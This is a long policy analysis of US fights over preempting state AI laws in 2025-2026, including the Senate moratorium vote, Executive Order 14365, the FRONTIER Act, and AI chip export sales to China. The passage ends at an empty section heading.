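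Governors and legislators of both parties objected. The most important Republican opponent was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz negotiated a five-year version that exempted some state laws on child safety and people's likenesses, unless those laws placed an undue burden on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June. That evening she joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 shortly after four the next morning.

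The moratorium had much more support than that vote suggests. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the five-year version had momentum until Blackburn withdrew. Thom Tillis, a Republican who was about to retire, was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it, though he still wanted to end state regulation. Once the deal had collapsed, a vote for the moratorium could no longer save it and would have given future opponents material for an attack ad.

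Republicans who supported the moratorium also had a reason to drop it. Some conservatives were uncomfortable voting for the budget with the AI provision in it, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Senate passed the budget 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House then passed it 218–214, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. One more Republican defection in the Senate, or two in the House, would have defeated Trump's main domestic bill. The earlier House vote is also a poor measure of support for the moratorium, since members were voting on taxes and health spending too. Neither chamber voted on the moratorium alone while the outcome was still in doubt.

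### The defence bill

Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November 2025, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act.

Supporters of preemption were better prepared than in July. Leicht expected the White House to be more involved now that it was no longer occupied with the budget, and the super PAC Leading the Future had announced a three-week, $10 million campaign for preemption. In the summer, supporters had mostly attacked state laws, but now they promised a federal framework and talked about competition with China.

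A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked during the same weeks. Leicht interpreted the leak as pressure on Congress. Legislators who were content with the status quo could let the defence bill's deadline pass, but they had less reason to do so if Trump was going to act without them. He thought the plan was weak because Republicans had not published any legislative text for wavering members to support, so those members could see which state laws they would lose but not what would replace them.

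The coalition against preemption included people as different as Steve Bannon and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and it only had to keep preemption out of the final text. Leicht also thought that voting for preemption without a replacement was becoming dangerous for anyone facing re-election. Party leaders left preemption out of the final bill in December. They negotiated in private, so it is hard to tell whether the missing text or the fear of voters mattered more.

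### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, but federal law overrides state law when Congress passes a statute to that effect or when an agency makes a rule under powers Congress has given it. Trump therefore directed federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws.

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose their BEAD "non-deployment" funds, money for purposes other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants,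 such as a promise by the state not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

Trump also asked two regulators to look for ways existing law could preempt state AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make a model alter truthful answers. His advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that left in place state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the draft bill, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

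State officials objected quickly. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue, and Broadband Breakfast reported separate complaints from the attorneys general of 22 states and Washington, D.C. In an article that December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made the basic legal objection that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. States may have to wait to sue over the funding threat, because federal courts normally require a concrete injury and a state that still has its money would struggle to show one.

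The administration has carried out the order slowly. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but Commerce missed its 11 March deadline and still had not published its list in late May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. That delay held up the communications commission, because Trump had told it to act within 90 days of the list's publication.

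The order's main success was in Colorado. In 2024 the state had passed a law requiring developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to retrain its model Grok to express Colorado's view of fairness, and that the law regulated conduct far outside the state (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*). The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing instead that a company can prevent unequal outcomes between groups only by treating people differently by race or sex, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

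Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. Weiser's office had agreed to the suspension because it had decided not to enforce the law until the state finished writing detailed rules. In May legislators voted 57 to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other to replace the law. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026).

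The lawsuit probably hastened this outcome, but Colorado had already postponed the original law twice, and a group convened by Governor Jared Polis had spent months on a replacement. No court ruled on whether the law was constitutional. The Justice Department's argument would be of little use against the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which do not concern discrimination. To challenge those, the government would more likely argue that mandatory safety disclosures violate free speech or that the laws interfere with interstate commerce.

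The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakens the interstate commerce argument. The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. It rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because of its effects elsewhere. A state that treats its own companies and those from other states alike is therefore in a fairly strong position.

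A second case has so far gone against the administration's side. Minnesota banned AI tools that turn a real person's picture into a sexual image, with penalties of up to $500,000, and only one legislator voted against the ban. xAI, whose image generator Grok Imagine was affected, sued on free-speech grounds in July 2026. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to block the law while the case continues, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, so the free-speech question is still open. xAI appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

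On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement claimed that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had by then repealed its law, which was the commission's main example.

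The threat to broadband funding could cost states the most. About $21 billion of BEAD's $42.45 billion is left over after the states' construction plans. In early September, NTIA released some of it for further construction but postponed its guidance on other uses. That guidance must also specify which states lose money because of their AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). At the end of the month, NTIA still had not issued it, and six senators, including Republicans Collins and Bill Cassidy, wrote to ask for it. New Hampshire alone is waiting for nearly $200 million (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

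The uncertainty may have made some states more cautious, but New York, Connecticut, Minnesota and Illinois all enacted AI laws after Trump signed the order. The White House had more success pressing fellow Republicans directly. On 12 February 2026 it wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia went on to unseat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not end his political career, though the primary wasn't a referendum on the issue.

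### The White House framework and the child-safety bills

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the four pages of recommendations for Congress that Trump had ordered. States could keep enforcing general laws against fraud and harm to children and could decide where data centres go. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026), states could not regulate the development of AI, penalise developers when someone else breaks the law with their product, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it. The ban on regulating development would probably override much of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The ban on penalising developers for other people's violations would prevent a state from reviving the broader liability in SB 1047.

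The White House had learned from 2025 that it needed to offer something in return for overriding state AI laws. Its framework included proposals on children's safety and electricity prices, which Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission technologist who favours light regulation, saw as an attempt to win more allies. House Republican leaders endorsed the framework at once. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, objected that it did not hold AI companies accountable. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, told AP that a law based on the framework could remove parts of the AI law in Texas, a Republican state, and leave others. The Texas law, which passed with support from both parties, prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide or crime.

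Blackburn had released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, the same week. She was open to a single federal law but wanted it to protect children and creators. The White House framework, by contrast, took the position that training AI on copyrighted works is legal but left the question to the courts. She described the framework only as a roadmap and welcomed the administration to the discussion.

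Republican leaders and the White House then looked for another bill to attach preemption to. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes a plan to add it to a package of children's online safety bills, which they hoped would attract Democrats. In June, Blackburn was reportedly leading similar talks in the Senate. The package was a better match than the defence bill because the children's bills dealt with technology and had their own committed supporters.

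The bargain was also difficult for those supporters. Trump had promised in his order that his draft bill would spare state child-safety laws, but the June talks covered preemption of state AI laws on the same subjects as the children's bills. Campaigners who had won protections in the states would have had to give some up for a federal law that might be weaker. By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no such package, and Republicans had lost both chambers in the midterms.

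### The case for one federal standard

Supporters of preemption most often argue that following many sets of state rules is expensive, and that small companies can least afford it. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the technology trade group CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. He estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Because the estimate assumes that state laws slow adoption, it can't be used to settle whether they do.

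Contradictory rules are better evidence for overriding state laws than the number of bills. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, points to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while other laws restrict the personal data they may collect or keep to do so. A company cannot always comply with both by following the strictest law. Butler replies that a strong federal law could set a common standard without a broad ban on state laws, because courts already set aside a state rule that directly conflicts with a federal one.

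A more principled argument is that states regulate people who cannot vote there. A developer will usually offer the same model across the country, so a strict law in California can determine what people in Ohio can use. California's legislators answer only to Californians, who may weigh safety and innovation differently than Ohioans do. Catastrophic risks also cross state borders, and even Fiefia thinks the federal government should deal with those.

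This reasoning supports a federal law on frontier AI better than it supports preemption without one, because the risks that cross borders would remain if Congress removed the state rules and put nothing in their place. The cost to small companies is a weak argument against the frontier laws, whose main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It is a stronger argument against laws like Colorado's original one, which also covered ordinary businesses that used AI to hire people or approve loans.

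Supporters also warn that preemption will become harder. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), argued that replacing state laws gets more complicated as states keep adding different ones. This is a good reason for Congress to act soon, but it doesn't help decide how strict the federal rules should be.

### The case for state authority

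Defenders of state laws point out that Congress took no vote on a general AI law while states were passing rules on deepfakes, chatbots and frontier models, so a ban on state action would often have meant no rules in practice. Cantwell cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as areas where states already protect consumers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

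States can also act faster and try different approaches. Fiefia called them "laboratories of democracy" and told a panel in December 2026 that even a three-year ban would be a lifetime in AI (Keith). Colorado's experience partly supports him, since it found its law unworkable and replaced it. Critics can answer that the law was never tested, because it had not taken effect, and that companies had faced two years of uncertainty about it. State experiments are also less informative when the largest states regulate the same national product, because nobody can compare a regulated version of a model with an unregulated one.

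Another objection is that the wording of preemption would invite lawsuits. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze in a House draft and warned that the industry would use it in court against state laws. Congress can list the state laws that survive, but someone still has to decide whether a rule about chatbots and teenagers regulates a model's development or its use. Companies would have good reason to argue for the broader reading of preemption, and a state might not enforce its law while the case was pending. Schruers answers that ambiguity already exists because states define AI products differently.

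On balance, the case for a single national standard is strongest for rules on how companies build frontier models, where states regulate the same few developers and the harms could be national. States have a better claim to regulate how people use AI in schools, hiring and consumer products. This division doesn't settle how strict federal rules should be, and it doesn't justify the 2025 moratorium, which would have covered both kinds of state law without putting federal rules in their place.

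### Why the opposition held together

Labour unions, child-safety campaigners, state legislators, safety advocates and Bannon's populists had little in common beyond preferring the existing law to preemption. Unions wanted states to keep their power to protect workers. Bannon wanted to stop large technology companies from getting their way in Washington, and Republican state legislators did not want to lose their authority. These groups could oppose the same provision without agreeing on the reasons or giving up any of their own demands.

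Passing a law is harder because all the partners have to prefer the same text to the status quo. Suppose a union wants limits on automated firing, a safety group wants audits of frontier models, and a conservative parents' group wants age checks on chatbots. All three would reject a bare moratorium. But a bill with only audits would give the union and the parents nothing, and adding the other two demands could drive away privacy advocates and Republicans who dislike labour regulation. Leicht similarly argued in 2025 that delay could stop the accelerationists but gave safety advocates no clear way to pass their own proposals.

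Blackburn and Cantwell led the amendment against the moratorium in July 2025, but the shared vote committed its supporters to little. Cantwell said afterwards that the vote would let Congress work on a national framework, and in 2026 she proposed independent audits of models before release. In June 2026 Blackburn was reportedly negotiating with the White House over a package that would override state laws. She had objected to Tennessee losing its protections without getting anything for them, and was willing to discuss preemption once she could get federal protections for children and performers in return.

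## The FRONTIER Act: federal safety rules in exchange for limits on states

On 4 June 2026, two members of the House published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state AI laws. Legislators release discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the ten-year moratorium in 2025, while Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had denounced it. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that she joined him because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

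### The June bargain

The draft's safety rules covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model. Broadband Breakfast reported that these companies would have had to publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day. A company that broke one rule for 30 days could have owed $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of California's SB 53.

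The draft would also have written CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, into law. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the office, up from $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. CAISI would have licensed the auditors, and the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for safety plans. State attorneys general could have enforced the rules alongside the federal government.

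In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would have overridden California's AB 2013, for example, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, because that law regulates how a company builds a model. States could still have regulated how people use AI. A law limiting how employers use AI to choose among job applicants would generally have survived, because it applies after the model's release. States would also have kept their general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights, and people could still have sued over defective products.

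Trahan defended this division in an interview with Hendrix (2026) for *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She wanted one federal standard for the model itself, while states would police AI where it affects people directly, such as in housing, hiring, health care and credit.

Development and use are hard to separate in practice. The draft's definition of development included choosing training goals, fine-tuning a model and testing it before release. Many state laws on chatbots and children apply to the company that offers the chatbot, but that company may be able to comply only by retraining the model. Charlie Bullock, who studies catastrophic risks from AI, expected courts to look at a law's actual effect. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court set aside a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an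 order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate.

On that reading, he thought the draft would almost certainly override Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also override the milder law Colorado had just passed to replace its original AI act. Chatbot laws like Idaho's might or might not survive.

### Who accepted the draft and who refused it

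Two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Their members would benefit because most of the safety duties would fall on a few frontier developers, while preemption would also free smaller companies from laws such as AB 2013. Four other representatives, two from each party, also backed the draft. One of them, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, argued that fifty different state laws could make the country fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

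Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, said she would welcome serious regulation of dangerous AI but would not accept limits on states' power to protect workers. She objected to preemption of state rules on both AI development and implementation, although the draft left implementation to the states. The service workers' union SEIU and more than 130 other groups signed a letter organised by Demand Progress against the draft.

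Leading House Democrats rejected the draft on the day it came out. The three co-chairs of the party's House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy (2026), Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They had spent months consulting unions, companies and civil society groups on AI, so they also had a stake in who led the party on the issue.

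State legislators, whose own powers were at stake, also objected. The 203 who wrote to Congress in June included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In their letter, quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 state lawmakers call on Congress to oppose Great American AI*, they complained that the draft would override state laws without a federal framework to replace them. They were wrong about frontier safety, because the draft copied and strengthened the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Their complaint was fairer about other laws on AI development. For instance, the draft offered only voluntary standards in place of California's watermarking requirement for AI-generated images.

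Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety advocacy group that had helped with the legislators' letter, went further and advertised against Trahan in her district. It announced the campaign on 1 June, three days before the draft came out, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. Trahan had already said publicly that she was working on a preemption bill, and a petition against the bill had gathered more than 4,000 signatures.

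*Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* reports that the two advertisements had a six-figure budget. One used footage of civil rights demonstrations from the 1960s and accused Trahan of siding with "AI oligarchs". The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots, a suicide and a school shooting. ARI's president, Brad Carson, was more measured in the *Boston Globe*, where he acknowledged that the draft preserved many state rules that apply after a model's release. His main objection was that it turned a minimum standard, which states may exceed, into a maximum.

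The advertisements blamed Trahan for harms that the draft mostly left to the states to regulate, and ignored its safety rules. But they had some basis, because the draft did put child-safety laws for chatbots at risk. Trahan also overstated her case when she told Keller that the draft did nothing to limit states' power over deployment.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The draft's sponsors split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Trahan and the draft's four other backers.

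The FRONTIER Act would cover companies that the June draft's revenue test would have missed, such as well-funded start-ups with few sales. It would count developers as large if they had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Large developers would be audited yearly on whether they followed their safety plans. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to that body's judgement.

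Developers would have to report any theft of model weights, while SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary determination or 90 days after a written finding. A company that defied the order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through these orders. This limit would also protect developers from improvised decisions. On 12 June the government had used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

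The sponsors also narrowed preemption. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting, rather than override all state laws on development. The clause was aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It explicitly protected laws on minors, and AB 2013 would probably have survived. The summary of the clause from Trahan's office listed no expiry date, although Keith reported that in December the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was still criticising a three-year limit on states. If the preemption no longer expires after three years, states would lose power over fewer subjects but for longer.

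In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December on a package combining the separate bills. After the Democrats won the midterms, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act instead. Under the outline she published on 19 November, federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Federal officials could also order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) explains. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

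A federal floor gives companies very little of the uniformity they wanted. If federal law requires an audit every year, a developer saves almost nothing when Congress overrides a state law requiring one every two years, and a state that requires audits every six months could keep doing so. The rewrite therefore removes most of what Obernolte won in the June draft, and in early December he had not signed on to it. Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

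She had not published the full text by late November, and the FRONTIER Act had not passed the House by early December. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It may face competition from a bill on testing and audits that Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, is drafting. His bill would set a federal floor. He accepts that federal rules can displace state ones if they set a reasonable standard, but says he would reject a ceiling.

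### The decision to refuse the June draft

If Congress had passed the June draft, the main gain would have been a federal agency with the staff and legal powers to regulate frontier developers. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them. Companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock fears that auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under the draft, federal officials would have had to write rules on conflicts of interest and could have withdrawn an auditor's licence. They could also have demanded better safety plans from companies such as xAI, which Bullock thinks complied with California's law by publishing a cursory plan.

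Those gains depended on how the Commerce Department used its powers, and the secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little concern about AI safety. The draft also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. In return, states would have lost some existing laws and, more importantly for Bullock, the chance to pass new ones between 2027 and 2029 as AI became more capable. He called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He wanted its critics to help fix it or propose a serious alternative.

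Safety groups could not have secured these gains just by accepting the draft. Bullock expected opposition from both parties, and Leicht, who liked the bill, also thinks in *The Flood* that it was never likely to pass. Realistically, groups like ARI could either negotiate over the text or campaign against it.

The argument for campaigning was that time favoured opponents of preemption, because states could keep passing laws and public concern about AI was growing. Axios suggested in June that a Democratic House could write stronger rules with fewer concessions to the industry. The terms improved seven weeks after the draft, when the sponsors limited preemption to roughly the subjects that the federal rules would cover. Bullock had predicted that most safety advocates would support or at least tolerate this exchange. Opposition to the draft probably contributed to the change, since the sponsors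 had asked for comments and the change answered the most common objection. The election better explains the November rewrite, because Trahan would no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill in the House.

Better terms matter little unless a bill passes, though, and none had by early December 2026. Bullock warned that without legislation, officials would keep responding to dangerous models case by case, as they had with Fable 5.

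Leicht worries more that future sponsors who care about frontier safety but disagree with the safety groups' allies on copyright or privacy have seen what happened to Trahan and may decide to say nothing. He also argues that ARI's allies against the moratorium, such as unions and child-safety groups, would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow safety rules.

There is little sign so far that the campaign scared legislators away. The draft's six backers all sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July, and it had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, up from five at its introduction, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI safety caucus that month. But these numbers don't count legislators who were put off, and others may have joined because AI had become a bigger issue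 with voters. After seeing Trahan move towards her critics, other Democrats could also decide to consult groups like ARI before they negotiate with a Republican, which would make bipartisan drafts rarer.

The case for rejecting the June text is stronger than the case for the advertisements. Bullock also rejected the text, but he said which changes would win his support. ARI could reply that a bill is easiest to change before its sponsors have committed to a text. But Carson's objections in the *Globe* were specific enough to negotiate over, and he could have made them without running advertisements that linked Trahan to dead children.

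### The votes from January 2027

In the new House, Democrats will have at least 41 more seats than the 218 needed for a majority, so they could pass Trahan's version without any Republicans. In the Senate, they will need four Republicans to end debate, and even a popular bill can fail at this stage. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity, but Senate Democrats blocked it on a 57–43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). From January, Senate Republicans could block an AI safety bill in the same way.

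President Trump is the larger obstacle to a federal floor. He has said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), but a floor would still let California or Illinois impose rules stricter than the federal ones. If he vetoed the bill, the Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and some House Republicans to override him.

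The July version would give Trump more of what he wants, but many Democrats might oppose it. If 60 of the 259 House Democrats voted no, for example, the bill would need 19 Republicans to reach 218. Enough Republicans might support it, but Democratic leaders, including Lieu, who has rejected a ceiling, will control the timetable. A compromise might override state laws only on the subjects that strong federal rules cover, and only for a fixed period. Democrats could instead attach a floor to the defence bill to make it harder for Trump to veto, though that bill would need Republican votes in the Senate too.

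## The fight over selling AI chips to China

Developers need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and very few companies can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, which is much harder to do with software or know-how. The United States has therefore limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sales to license, so a president can tighten or loosen the limits without a vote in Congress.

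President Trump and David Sacks have favoured some sales of AI chips to China. China hawks, including several Republican committee chairs, oppose these sales. Both sides say they are defending the American lead over China.

### The case for selling and the case for refusing

Supporters of sales want Chinese AI companies to keep relying on American technology. Engineers write software for the chips they have, so a company that has built everything on Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to switch to chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. If the United States cuts China off, Huawei gains customers and the money to improve its chips. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD, which would both profit from the sales, made a similar argument in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They warned that overly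 broad limits could speed up China's development of its own chips and cause American companies to lose a market.

Opponents answer that China is short of computing power and that every chip sold eases the shortage. Chinese developers could use the chips to compete with American models, and China's armed forces could use them too. While supplies are tight, selling a chip to China also leaves one fewer for American companies to buy. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants Congress to review chip exports much as it reviews arms sales. Hawkish legislators risk little politically by opposing the sales, since few voters object to toughness on China.

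Chinese demand gives each side some support. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that companies asked BIS for permission to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Chinese buyers evidently still want American chips, as the dependence argument predicts. But demand on that scale suggests that they can't get enough good chips at home, so sales would relieve a shortage.

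The Chinese government's behaviour counts against the dependence argument. Beijing did not let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip until mid-2026, months after Trump had agreed to the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. A government that stops its companies from buying chips they want probably plans to replace those chips whatever Washington decides. Supporters of sales can reply that Beijing learned not to rely on Nvidia from earlier American bans, which is plausible but hard to test.

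Much of the disagreement is about timing. If the next few years of AI development matter most, selling chips now helps China where it is weakest, but if the contest lasts for decades, keeping Huawei small could matter more. The choice also depends on how quickly China could make good chips in large numbers, which is why many hawks want to restrict chipmaking machines as well. On the evidence so far, the case for refusing to sell is stronger, because China's chip shortage is visible and Beijing has shown little willingness to depend on American chips.

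### Four decisions in 2025

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries could buy limited numbers, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. One purpose was to stop chips or their computing power from reaching China through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it.

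Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in foreign data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly to supply computing power to China.

Trump's policy on direct sales changed just as quickly. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the American limits. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for it, which in practice stopped sales. It reversed course in July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China.

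Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to limit this discretion with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill. With White House support, Nvidia led the campaign to remove it, and party leaders left it out of the final text in December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

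The same month, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The government would take 25 per cent of the revenue. BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026, under which it would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The administration had blocked sales of the H20 nine months earlier, and Congress had not voted on either decision.

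### What Commerce approved

Export licences are normally confidential, so legislators and the public knew little about how BIS was using its discretion. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Mast used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the applications and approvals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. These included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together about 31 per cent of the total.

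All four companies are now on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called their share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the national security risk. His criticism is fairest for Tencent, because the Pentagon had listed it in January 2025, long before BIS approved its chips. According to Business Today, the Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew them, and listed them again only in June, after the approvals.

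BIS approved less than a tenth of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba had asked for. Commerce says the January rule added significant national security requirements, and Nvidia says its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

Chips approved for sale have also not necessarily been delivered. The entries in the records, which run to 11 May, are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

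The policy transferred much less computing power to China than its critics feared, and earned Nvidia much less than the company had hoped. Beijing's reluctance explains at least part of the shortfall, and a president can't count on that reluctance to continue.

### Megaspeed and the rule on remote access

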